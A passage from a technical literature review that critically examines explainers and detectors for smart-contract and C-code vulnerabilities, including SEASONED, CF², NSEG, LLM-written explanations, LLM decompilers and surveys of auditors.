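Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) added counterfactuals to the training data in *VISION*. They took 13,778 C functions, only 429 of which had a flaw in checking input, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one with a minimal edit that added or removed such a flaw. A detector trained only on the original functions was 51.8% accurate on a test set of originals and their rewrites, and it classified both members of a pair correctly in 4.5% of cases. Accuracy rose to 97.8% when rewrites made up 40% of the training data, and the detector got both members right in 95.8% of pairs when they made up half.

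These gains may not carry over to real flaws, because GPT-4o-mini wrote about 97% of the flawed functions in the full collection, from which the test set came. The detector could have learned to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style. Egea and colleagues print two rewritten flawed functions, both containing a comment that announces the vulnerability, and don't say whether they removed such comments. Accuracy on the original functions alone would have been more informative.

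The effect on explanations is also unclear. Egea and colleagues ran Illuminati on the detectors and measured the distance between the average explanations of flawed and safe functions. The distance was largest, at 0.0016, when half the functions were rewritten, but it was below 0.0002 when 40% or 60% were, less than the 0.0006 with none. Because the measure changes this much between similar mixes, it is weak evidence that the detector's reasons improved.

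### No test on vulnerable bytecode

CFExplainer, Coca and VISION analyse C or C++ source. Nobody appears to have published a test of a post-hoc counterfactual explainer on a detector that finds vulnerable contracts from bytecode. *SEASONED* comes closest, but it builds counterfactuals into the detector and looks for exploiter contracts rather than vulnerable ones.

Contracts would suit such a test well because researchers can compile counterfactuals that are real programs. A researcher could write the bank's withdrawal function in two versions, one with the faulty order of steps and one that pays last, compile both with the same settings, and check whether the detector's verdict changes. If it does, the explainer's cuts should fall on the blocks that differ. If the detector flags both versions, any explanation implying that paying last would clear the warning is unfaithful.

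## A detector with a built-in counterfactual: SEASONED

SEASONED (September 2025) trains its detector and explainer together, whereas CFExplainer probes a finished detector. It splits a graph of the contract's bytecode into a part that should look malicious on its own and a remainder that should look harmless, then uses the malicious-looking part to reach its verdict. Its developers call the system self-explanatory because the explanation is a step in the calculation.

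SEASONED looks for exploiter contracts, so in the DAO case it would try to flag the attacker's contract, not the fund with the reentrancy flaw. Attackers rarely publish their source, so such a detector has to work from bytecode. Attackers also have to deploy the contract before they can use it, which leaves a short time for a warning.

### Instructions linked in three ways

SEASONED uses the older framework Vandal to translate the bytecode into a form with named variables instead of a stack. It then builds a graph in which each node is a single instruction or constant, where a control-flow graph would have a whole block. The edges are of three kinds:

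- Control edges join a jump to the start of a block it can lead to.
- Data edges join an instruction that produces a value to the instructions that use it.
- Effect edges join instructions that read or write the same place in storage or memory.

In the bank's withdrawal function, data edges would connect the SLOAD that reads the balance to the CALL that sends that amount. An effect edge would connect the same SLOAD to the SSTORE that resets the balance. Control edges would connect the check that the payment succeeded to the block containing the SSTORE.

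A relational GNN processes this graph, learning separate weights for each kind of edge. It has two layers and represents each instruction with only eight numbers. Detection became much worse when the developers kept just one kind of edge. Keeping both control and data edges came closest to the full graph's performance.

Vandal's known errors in recovering jumps carry over into this graph. SEASONED's developers did not rebuild their graphs with another tool, so nobody knows how much these errors matter for exploiter contracts.

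### Dividing the graph

A small network gives each edge a weight w, based on the average of the numbers that describe its two instructions. SEASONED then adds random noise and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, as PGExplainer does. If the value is above 0.5, the edge goes into the "factual" part of the graph, and otherwise it goes into the "counterfactual" part. An edge therefore enters the factual part with probability σ(w), which is 88% for a weight of 2, 50% for a weight of 0, and 12% for a weight of −2. An instruction belongs to both parts if it has edges in both.

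The detector scores each part as if it were a contract of its own. P_S is the probability that the factual part is malicious, and P_R is the same for the counterfactual part, the remainder. The counterfactual loss depends on the contract's true label:

malicious: L_CF = −log((1 + P_S − P_R) / 2)

benign: L_CF = log(1 + P_S + P_R)

| True label | P_S (factual) | P_R (remainder) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
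| Malicious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Malicious | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.598 |
| Malicious | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.357 |
| Malicious | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.357 |
| Benign | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.182 |

For a malicious contract, the loss is small when the factual part scores high and the remainder scores low. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can't distinguish the third row, where the factual part alone would not trigger a warning, from the fourth, where the remainder still would. This does little harm if training pushes the scores to 1 and 0. For a benign contract, the loss is small when both scores are low, however the edges are divided between the two parts.

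The final verdict uses neither score directly. SEASONED averages the vector of the whole graph with the vector of the factual part and passes the result through its last layer. The complete training loss is

L = L_CL + α L_CF + β L_MI + γ L_SP

L_CL penalises wrong verdicts. L_MI penalises overlap between the information in the two vectors that SEASONED averages, so that the factual part adds new information. L_SP sums the sizes of the edge weights and is meant to keep the factual part small.

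### Near-perfect detection on a small collection

SEASONED's dataset contains 359 exploiter contracts from five public records of attacks between June 2016 and January 2025, and 1,196 benign contracts from a list kept by Forta, a blockchain monitoring service. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, SEASONED reached an F1 score of 0.9988. It raised no false alarms and missed about one exploiter in total. Two earlier exploiter detectors, LookAhead and Skyeye, scored 0.94 on the same data, and Forta's own detector scored 0.71.

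Most of SEASONED's detection performance comes from the graph. The same relational network without a built-in explanation also raised no false alarms and, with a recall of 99.2%, missed only about two more exploiters than SEASONED did.

A test with 1,196 benign contracts is too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate. Even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.25%. *LookAhead* describes a collection of 375 exploiter contracts and 210,643 others, which is probably closer to the mix a scanner would be run on. At a rate of 0.25%, the 210,643 other contracts would produce about 530 false alarms, compared with 374 correct warnings. SEASONED's precision on such a mix could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

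The developers also trained SEASONED on the oldest tenth of the contracts, about 155, and tested it on later ones, where its F1 was 0.93. The plain relational network scored 0.64. It detected every exploiter, but more than half of its warnings were wrong. With the oldest fifth for training, SEASONED scored 0.98 and the plain network 0.97, so in this test the built-in explanation helped mainly when training data was very scarce.

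SEASONED's F1 of 0.93 on later contracts is far higher than VASCOT's across years, but its precision was 88%. If the later contracts had the same share of benign contracts as the whole collection, SEASONED wrongly flagged about 4% of the benign ones. With LookAhead's share of benign contracts, that rate would produce around 23 false alarms for every correct warning.

The developers think SEASONED carries over to newer contracts because its explanations capture features of attacks that don't change over time. This is still a guess, because they tested variants with parts of the loss removed, but not on the newer contracts, and did not report how good the explanations of those contracts were.

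SEASONED also reached an F1 of 0.95 after training on 40 randomly chosen contracts, about nine of which would have been exploiters. Either the method needs very little training data, or the exploiters in this collection share an obvious feature. The developers do not mention removing near-copies, which may also have raised the scores.

### Two explainers that look for both properties

The SEASONED paper uses PS and PN to compare the detector's explanations with those of four post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are designed only for sufficiency, while CF² and NSEG are designed for both sufficiency and necessity.

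Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, introduced CF², short for counterfactual and factual reasoning. It learns a mask for each graph by minimising

size of the mask + λ (α L_f + (1 − α) L_c)

L_f reaches zero when the highlighted part alone puts the original verdict ahead of the runner-up by at least 0.5. With two classes, that means a probability of at least 0.75. L_c reaches zero when the rest of the graph puts the runner-up ahead by at least 0.5. α balances the two terms, and CF² normally sets it to 0.6, which slightly favours sufficiency.

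One test of CF² used a set of molecules, some of which cause mutations because they contain a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. A purely counterfactual explainer can reverse the prediction by breaking a few bonds in that structure. It reached a PN of 96% but a PS of 7%, because those few bonds alone are not enough for the model to classify a molecule as mutagenic. GNNExplainer reached a PS of 97% and a PN of 72%, and CF² reached a PS of 100% and a PN of 97%.

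NSEG, from Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, tries to maximise the probability that a highlighted part is necessary and sufficient at once. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly in general, so NSEG maximises a lower bound:

PNS ≥ max(0, PN + PS − 1)

If 85% of explanations are sufficient and 54% are necessary, at least 39% must be both. NSEG also tests necessity more thoroughly than CF², which checks only the graph left after removing the highlight. NSEG averages the detector's output over many graphs that differ from the highlight.

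### PS and PN on bytecode

The table lists the scores that SEASONED's developers report, along with Cai and colleagues' bound. The last three rows are versions of SEASONED, each with one part of the loss removed.

| Explainer | PS | PN | Both, at least | Mean size of the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 714 |
| PGExplainer | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 662 |
| CF² | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 572 |
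| NSEG | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 492 |
| SEASONED | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 647 |
| without L_CF | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0 | 422 |
| without L_SP | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1,151 |
| without L_MI | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 688 |

CF² has the same scores as SEASONED with a highlight 12% smaller. NSEG scores within three points of SEASONED on PN and two points higher on PS, with a highlight 24% smaller. The developers write that the PN of CF² and NSEG "remains limited", but their table contradicts this. On these numbers, building the explainer into the detector gave no better explanations than adding a good one afterwards. It didn't save time either, as training took 1,122 seconds, compared with 1,115 to 1,249 for a plain detector plus one of the post-hoc explainers.

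The ranking mostly follows what each method optimises, which is why GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have a low PN. For malicious contracts, L_CF favours a high P_S and a low P_R, which is nearly the same as favouring high PS and PN. SEASONED still deserves some credit, because it does as well as CF² using a rule it learned from other contracts, while CF² and NSEG tune a new mask on each contract they explain.

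The PN of 1.0 must come only from the contracts that SEASONED flags, which are the ones an auditor would want explained. If SEASONED classifies a contract as benign, removing the highlighted part should leave it benign, and that counts as a failure for PN.

The version of SEASONED without L_CF had a detection F1 of 0.99 but a PN of only 0.15. In 85% of cases, the remainder still looked malicious after SEASONED had removed the supposed reason for the verdict. Detection accuracy was therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of the explanations.

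*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) supports this with a proof that the smallest part of an input that reveals the class can be a completely unfaithful explanation on some tasks, because a faithful explanation has to cover every cause of the verdict. If an exploiter contract has two separate attack routines, a training method that rewards only small, convincing highlights will mark just one. L_CF requires the rest of the contract to look harmless, so SEASONED has to mark both.

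The size of the highlights is less impressive. The developers say their graphs have millions of nodes in total. If that means at least two million, the average graph has about 1,300 nodes or more, and a highlight of 647 nodes may cover up to half of it. The penalty may be part of the reason. In the formulas as printed, L_SP pulls every edge weight towards zero, but an edge with zero weight still has an even chance of entering the factual part.

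The reported settings are also inconsistent. The developers report a penalty strength, γ, of 0.1, but in their chart the mean size is 1,484 at that value and 647 only at 0.5. The table's results probably come from γ = 0.5.

### Which output the scores describe

A built-in explanation is not automatically faithful. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested several such designs on graph classification and found it "hard to assert that self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design". The results depended heavily on the data set, most clearly when compared with an uninformed baseline. SEASONED's evaluation has no uninformed baseline, such as a random split of the edges into parts of the same size.

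PS and PN compare verdicts from a single model, but SEASONED has more than one output. It computes its verdict from the average of two vectors, one for the whole graph and one for the factual part. Because the last step is a single layer, the log-odds of the verdict, log(p / (1 − p)), are the average of the log-odds that the two vectors would give separately. If the whole graph scores 0.9 and the factual part 0.3, the verdict is 0.66, and SEASONED flags the contract even though the factual part, which is its explanation, looks benign on its own.

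The SEASONED paper does not state which output was used to compute PS and PN. It explains the PN of 0.15 by noting that, without L_CF, nothing keeps the remainder's score near zero. This suggests that PS and PN were computed from P_S and P_R, the two side scores that L_CF trains directly.

To test the real verdict, the remainder would have to be run through the complete detector as a new contract. SEASONED would then divide the remainder again and average in the score of its most suspicious part. If the remainder scored 0.2 and that part 0.9, the verdict would be 0.60, which is still a warning, but PN on the side scores would count the removal as a success. The true PN may be close to 1.0, but the published figure doesn't establish it.

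L_MI makes this gap more worrying because it trains the factual part's vector to share as little information as possible with the whole graph's vector. The better this training works, the more the other half of the verdict depends on information missing from the explanation.

The developers defend this design with a proof that it maximises a lower bound on an ideal training objective. One step requires that the two vectors share no more information when the label is known than when it is unknown, which isn't true in general. For example, two independent coin tosses share no information, but once we know whether they match, either toss determines the other. The proof also concerns only detection, so even if it held, it would not show that the explanations are faithful.

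### One attack with marked code

PS and PN don't measure whether a highlight contains the attack. To test this, the developers used a reconstruction of the 2020 attack on Harvest Finance, a platform that invests its users' tokens. Security researchers had written the reconstruction as a demonstration and published its source. The developers marked the code responsible for the attack, compiled the contract, and compared the marked nodes with the factual part.

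The graph has 1,602 nodes, and 1,016 of them belong to the attack. SEASONED flagged the contract, and its factual part contained 1,272 nodes, including all 1,016 attack nodes. Precision and IoU are therefore both 80%. Because most of this contract is attack code, a random selection would have 63% precision, and highlighting the entire contract would have scored 63% IoU.

This result is better than it looks in one respect. None of the 330 nodes SEASONED left out belonged to the attack, while a random 330 would have included about 209 attack nodes. Part of the full coverage comes from SEASONED's counting rule, which puts an instruction in the factual part if any one of its edges is there. If coin tosses divided the edges, an instruction with three edges would be included seven times out of eight. Coin tosses would still have missed many of the 1,016 attack nodes, so the division does reflect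 something real about the contract.

For an auditor, the gain is modest. Someone who read only the highlighted instructions would still read 79% of the contract.

The example is also easy. A demonstration contains little besides the attack, whereas an attacker's contract may include much else. The records the developers searched cover the period of the Harvest Finance attack, so their collection probably included the original exploiter contract. If the training set did too, SEASONED had already learned from a contract with the same logic. One case also can't show average performance, and the ISSTA study and ORACAL both had worked examples that looked better than their averages.

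### What the highlights have in common

The developers compared the factual parts of exploiter and benign contracts. Control edges made up 34% of the edges in the exploiters' factual parts and 19% in the benign ones, while effect edges made up 6% and 13%, respectively. The average path was 10.5 steps long for exploiters and 3.6 for benign contracts. They conclude that exploiters rely on long chains of execution, while benign contracts are geared more toward moving data in memory.

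The benign highlights in this comparison mean little, because the loss doesn't constrain which edges enter the factual part of a benign contract. The opcode figures also don't support the claim that exploiters' highlights contain more jump instructions. JUMPI makes up 7% of the benign highlights and 5% of the exploiters'. The other jump instructions fall outside the benign top five, so their shares there are unknown.

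In the Harvest Finance contract, SEASONED highlights three paths with similar stretches of JUMPI, REVERT and JUMPDEST. Its developers connect these with the attack's repeated flash loans (loans repaid within the same transaction) and token exchanges, all of which require calls to other contracts. They may be right, but Solidity's compiler also inserts a conditional jump and a REVERT after ordinary external calls to handle failures, so honest contracts that make many calls contain the same stretches.

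These patterns could also arise without the model locating an attack, because the network that divides the graph and the network that judges the parts learn together and can settle on a convention that satisfies the loss. Suppose the judging network classifies any graph with many control edges as malicious and any graph with few as harmless. The dividing network could then achieve perfect PS and PN just by recognising from the whole graph that a contract is malicious and sending its control edges to the factual part.

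The published evidence doesn't rule this out. Control edges are more common in the exploiters' highlights, and in the Harvest Finance contract the control edges on the highlighted paths are missing from the remainder. However, a division by edge type alone would probably not have left out 330 nodes without removing any of the attack. Testing both parts on the plain relational network could settle the matter, because that detector uses the same graphs but was not trained with the dividing network. If it also flagged the factual parts but not the remainders, the explanations would reflect a real difference between the two.

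### Stability on two small contracts

The developers tested whether irrelevant code disturbs the explanations. They added random nodes to the graphs of the two smallest exploiters, which had 169 and 472 nodes, and counted how many entered the factual part. Only a few did in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which doubled the number of nodes in the larger graph, 113 of the 472 added nodes (24%) entered the factual part.

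SEASONED evidently ignores most random additions, at least in small contracts. The count doesn't show whether the original nodes stayed highlighted, as stability would require. The developers chose small contracts because larger ones are hard to draw, but measuring the overlap between two highlights doesn't require drawing them. SEASONED generally kept more of its recall under such disturbances than the plain networks did, but targeted changes to 5% of a graph's edges still cut its recall to 51%.

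Nobody has compared the explanations of retrained copies, although cross-validation produced ten copies of SEASONED and any two of them could have explained the same contract. The random noise could also make explanations unstable. If SEASONED still adds it after training, two runs of one copy could highlight different edges. The developers introduce the noise as a training device, though, so SEASONED may not use it afterwards.

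### Work since September 2025

No independent replication of SEASONED appears to have been published, though its developers have released their 359 exploiter contracts. The most similar system is FinDet, which appeared in the same month in *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (2025). It also looks for exploiter contracts using only bytecode, but it uses a large language model. Because such models handle compiled code badly, FinDet first extracts a description of what the contract is meant to do. It also estimates the model's certainty instead of accepting a plain yes or no.

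The FinDet paper attributes the limited range and effectiveness of earlier detectors to unbalanced samples, in which exploiters are very rare. SEASONED's dataset avoids that problem by including one exploiter for every three or four benign contracts, but a scanner of the real blockchain would not encounter that ratio.

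## Do explanations help auditors? Expert ratings and written explanations

Researchers can calculate PS, PN and IoU without involving an auditor, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone judge a warning correctly or find a flaw faster. Surveys, expert ratings and user experiments come closer to showing this, but most record what people think of an explanation, and few check whether it improved their work.

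### What auditors use and what they ask for

*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 27 developers and 22 auditors who work on leading decentralised finance platforms, which offer trading and lending through smart contracts. Auditing was mostly manual. About three quarters of the auditors spent at most a fifth of their audit time on security tools, and practitioners had no use for MAIAN or Oyente, the academic tools that supplied the labels for several learned detectors.

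Developers cared most about catching every flaw. Auditors worried more about false alarms, because they have to sort through the warnings. A good explanation would often let them dismiss a false alarm quickly.

The auditors were lukewarm about the tools they had. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, 28.5% gave a 4 or 5 and 38.1% gave a 1 or 2. The paper's text mistakenly reports the first group as 52.4%, which is the share who gave a 3 or 4.

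The tools' record on real attacks may explain some of this. Chaliasos and colleagues ran five tools, including Slither and Mythril, on the targets of 127 attacks that together cost $2.3 billion. The tools have rules for the flaws behind 32 of these attacks, and they found the flaw in 11 cases, all reentrancy. Slither found all 11 but also produced 69 other reentrancy findings that the attackers did not use. The most common causes of the attacks were missing checks in a contract's logic and manipulated prices, which none of the five tools checks for. Learned vulnerability detectors mostly target the same classic flaws, so even perfect explanations of their verdicts would have done little to prevent three quarters of these attacks.

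Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, asked 150 people about explanations. They recruited them through Prolific, a paid-survey platform, and about a quarter were auditors. Slither was the most popular tool (77%), followed by Mythril (51%), and nobody reported using one based on machine learning. When a tool reports a flaw, 82% wanted a short description, 82% a suggested fix, and 78% the exact location. Scores over opcode counts provide none of these. A highlighted graph node can provide the location if the auditor can trace it back to the code.

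All but two of the 150 respondents said they have more confidence in a warning that comes with an explanation. This evidence is limited because the questionnaire only described a warning with an explanation and one without, and asked how confident respondents would be that each was real. Nobody examined an actual warning. The answers suggest that explanations make people more likely to believe a warning, but they might also make people more likely to believe a false alarm, which would waste an auditor's time.

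In the same survey paper, Abdelaziz, one of DLVA's two developers, and his colleagues tested DLVA and five other tools on 653 contracts with manually verified labels. The reported rates imply that DLVA found 2 of the 95 reentrant contracts and flagged 11 of the 90 safe ones. Slither, which DLVA was trained to imitate, found 94 and flagged 16. Abdelaziz and colleagues blame DLVA's cautious threshold. That could explain the missed flaws, but not why DLVA flagged safe contracts at about six times the rate of reentrant ones. A mismatch between these contracts and DLVA's training data, or a fault in the test setup, seems more likely. Eleven of DLVA's 13 warnings on these reentrant and safe contracts were false, so no explanation would have made them worth much to an auditor.

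### Experts rate a language model's explanations

Language models can write the short descriptions and suggested fixes that practitioners ask for. In *Smart-LLaMA-DPO*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the fairly small eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 to give a verdict on a contract and explain that verdict. The model reads Solidity source code, so it can't run on the contracts that bytecode detectors are meant for.

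Training had three stages. The model first read about 186,000 contracts, then learned from labelled contracts with explanations that experts had corrected. In the third stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of explanations for the same contract, one of which experts preferred. For each pair, DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)] )

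Here y_w is the preferred explanation and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

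This training rewards text that experts like. For the rejected versions, experts wrote basically correct explanations that left out some of the analysis, so training on these pairs teaches the model thoroughness more than accuracy. The loss does not compare an explanation with whatever led the model to its verdict.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the explanations for 1,061 contracts. Five experts each spent eight hours on one category of flaw, rating correctness, thoroughness and clarity from 1 to 4. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rated the same explanations. The table gives the share of explanations rated 3 or 4. FTSmartAudit and iAudit are earlier systems that also write explanations.

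| System | Correct, experts | Thorough, experts | Clear, experts | Correct, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, without the extra training | 64.3% | 68.3% | 77.3% | 70.1% |
| FTSmartAudit | 66.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| iAudit | 70.2% | 72.8% | 84.0% | 75.1% |
| Smart-LLaMA-DPO | 81.1% | 83.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |

Smart-LLaMA-DPO leads on every measure, but the experts had 40 hours to rate 4,244 explanations, from four systems on 1,061 contracts. That is an average of 34 seconds each to read the code and the explanation, give three ratings and write a rationale. Only one expert covered each category, so we can't tell how far two experts would have agreed.

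The automated judge gave all four systems higher marks than the experts did. It also helped choose the explanations used to train Smart-LLaMA-DPO, which could have biased it in that system's favour. But the gap between the judge's marks and the experts' is about the same for iAudit, so any such bias was probably small.

The ratings look more doubtful when compared with the models' verdicts. LLaMA 3.1 without the extra training gave the right verdict on only about half of the contracts, yet the experts rated 64% of its explanations as correct. About 160 explanations of wrong verdicts must therefore have received a good mark for correctness. Smart-LLaMA-DPO gave the right verdict on about 94% of the contracts, but the experts marked down the correctness of 19% of its explanations. For roughly one contract in eight, it therefore gave the right verdict with an explanation the experts considered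 wrong.

Yu and colleagues give an example of this from an earlier stage of training. The model correctly judged a contract safe from reentrancy, but its explanation wrongly said that the contract reduces the balance before it makes the external call. The call comes first, so an auditor who relied on this explanation would have misunderstood the contract. Yu and colleagues also describe the order inconsistently, since their introduction says the contract changes no balance after the call.

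### Correct descriptions and actual reasons

An explanation may describe the code correctly and still have nothing to do with the verdict. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this, because in its system, VulnLens, one model describes the code and another judges it. A language model describes each C or C++ function from seven angles, such as data flow, memory access and control flow. It doesn't know whether the function is flawed, and its instructions forbid it to give a verdict. A separately trained detector then decides, using the code and the seven descriptions.

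Two reviewers each checked 210 descriptions per model, covering 30 functions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one reviewer rated 205 as fully correct and the other 209. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller open model, the figures were 122 and 138. Across both models, the reviewers gave the same correctness rating 83% of the time.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is partly due to easy questions. The printed example is a function from the emulator QEMU that reads from a block of memory without checking that the position is inside it. Four of the seven descriptions mostly list what the function doesn't do: allocate memory, branch, take a lock or open files. The description of memory access is the valuable one, and it correctly states that no visible check limits the position.

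When Trad and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly whether this function was vulnerable, it answered no, even though it could describe the flaw accurately. Its accuracy on 526 test functions fell from 68.3% to 65.4% when it received its own descriptions along with the code.

The trained detector did use the descriptions, since its F1 score fell from 77.2% to 67.1% when Trad and colleagues withheld them at test time. But the descriptions' accuracy hardly mattered. When the smaller model wrote them, the F1 of three versions of the detector fell by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. An auditor could therefore read seven accurate descriptions that had not influenced the verdict, or a wrong one that had. Trad and colleagues withheld all seven descriptions at once, but withholding them one at a time would show which ones a given verdict depended on, much as PN does for graph nodes.

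### When two explanations disagree

Shin and colleagues, whose Java defect-prediction study found that LIME's explanations change when the model does, also tested how readers react. They showed 14 graduate students with two to five years of Java experience pairs of different explanations of the same prediction, and asked how far they agreed that both led them to the same understanding of it. Twelve of the 14 disagreed when the explanations covered why the model had called a file defective, 11 when they covered why it had judged two files differently, and 10 when they covered why its prediction had changed between releases.

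The explanations therefore differ enough for readers to notice and draw different conclusions. But the students saw the explanations side by side, which makes differences easy to spot. An auditor normally sees only one and has no reason to suspect that a retrained detector would have produced a different one. Shin and colleagues also did not check which understanding, if any, was right. An earlier survey they cite ranked LIME and BreakDown as the two most useful of several ways to explain such predictions, so practitioners' approval did not reveal the instability.

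None of these studies compares auditors' speed or accuracy with and without an explanation of a bytecode verdict. The Facebook study of counterfactuals had no group without explanations. *SuiGPT MAD* (2024) reports a user study with 12 developers, but it concerns a decompiler, a tool that turns bytecode back into readable code. Its contracts also run on Sui, a different blockchain. In *The Incredible Shrinking Context... in a Decompiler Near You* (2024), participants judged which of three Ethereum decompilers best recovered a function's logic, so this study also collected ratings of the output.

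A proper experiment would not be hard to set up. Auditors would receive real and false warnings about contracts without source code. Each warning would be randomly assigned to appear alone, with the detector's explanation, or with a random highlight of the same size. Researchers would compare how long auditors took and how often they decided correctly. The random highlight matters because of the survey by Abdelaziz and colleagues. If any explanation makes people trust a warning, only a comparison with a meaningless one can show what the content contributes.

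### Making the bytecode readable

An auditor who can read the contract can check a warning without knowing why the detector raised it. Decompilers are therefore another way to help auditors, provided the readable code they produce is faithful to the original program.

Traditional decompilers produce annotated pseudocode that is hard to follow. Language models write much more natural code, but it may no longer match the program. *SuiGPT MAD* reported in 2024 that GPT-4, when given long code, replaced parts of it with comments and left out or invented functions, so the developers fed it one function at a time. *SmartDecompiler-R1* describes a subtler problem, which is that language models tend to correct code as they translate it. In the bank's withdrawal function, such a correction could move the SSTORE ahead of the CALL. The auditor would then read a safe function, conclude that the warning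 was false, and miss a real flaw.

In *SCDBench*, Qin, Song and Gervais (2026) set out how to test for such errors. They took 600 real contracts with public source and gave three language models only the bytecode, written out as opcodes, and public lists that suggest function names. They then checked, in order, whether the output was complete, compiled, had the right public functions, and behaved like the original. For the last check, they ran both versions on the same 227,383 test cases and compared the returned data, failures, event logs and storage changes.

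The best model got 42 of the 600 contracts completely right. This is a strict standard, because the contracts have 24 public functions on average, and a decompiler that got each function right 90% of the time would get a whole contract of that size right only about 8% of the time. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are no longer the strongest, and they had only one attempt. Allowing a second attempt to fix compiler errors improved the results substantially.

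Qin and colleagues also describe DiSCo, a 2025 system by Su and colleagues that leaves the language model unchanged. It divides the bytecode into meaningful units, uses a graph to choose variable names, and assembles the prompt. DiSCo has explicit measures of quality, but Qin and colleagues find too little detail about its data and tests for others to repeat the tests. Other systems report scores for structure. *Augmenting Smart Contract Decompiler Output through Fine-grained Dependency Analysis* (2025), for example, measures accuracy on function boundaries, variable types and attributes, but decompiled code could get all of these right and still behave wrongly.

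Replaying calls has a practical advantage over the tests for detector explanations because the original bytecode is always on the chain. An auditor can compile the readable version and compare the two even for a contract that never had public source. However, the replayed calls miss some errors because they exercise only 77.8% of the code.

Tests can also miss reentrancy in code that they run. If the bank pays a recipient that does not call back, the faulty and corrected versions of the withdrawal function return the same data and leave the same balance in storage. Only a recipient that calls the function again would reveal the difference, and the inputs that Qin and colleagues describe (random values, constants from the contract, boundary values and a preparatory call) do not include one. A decompiler that silently repaired the flaw could therefore pass. SmartDecompiler-R1 addresses this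 with a second criterion, vulnerability consistency, which requires the decompiled contract to have the same flaws as the original. Its developers report that it does significantly better on this criterion than other methods based on language models, and that its execution consistency is 46.23% above that of existing decompilers.

*Automating Comment Generation for Smart Contract from Bytecode* (2025) also generates written descriptions, working directly from bytecode for contracts without source, but warns that decompilation errors can make them misleading. An auditor can check decompiled code by replaying it against the original, but has to check a written description by reading the code.

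### General models as auditors

General language models now audit contracts themselves, and their reports are written explanations too. In October 2026, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, repeated an earlier test of GPT-4 on 142 flawed Solidity contracts. Averaged over nine types of flaw, GPT-4 found 90% of the flaws, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. They used a version from 2023 and left out reasoning models, so these figures are weak evidence of what auditors can use today. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), from March, tested newer models that work as agents. Most of them caught missing access controls, simple reentrancy and arithmetic errors, but they consistently missed flaws specific to one platform's design, and the study recommends them as a first filter before human review. It also cites a result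 relevant to explanations, in which a hint about how the flaw works raised GPT-5.2's score on one set of tasks from 62.5% to 76.4%. That hint was designed to be correct, whereas a detector's explanation may be wrong. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) examined 83 packaged sets of auditing instructions for agents and found that 19 of them use older vulnerability analysers, with Slither in 18. In a survey on the security of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique used on many blockchains, *SoK* (2026) reports that more than 80% of both developers and auditors expect AI auditing to outperform three quarters of security researchers within three years.
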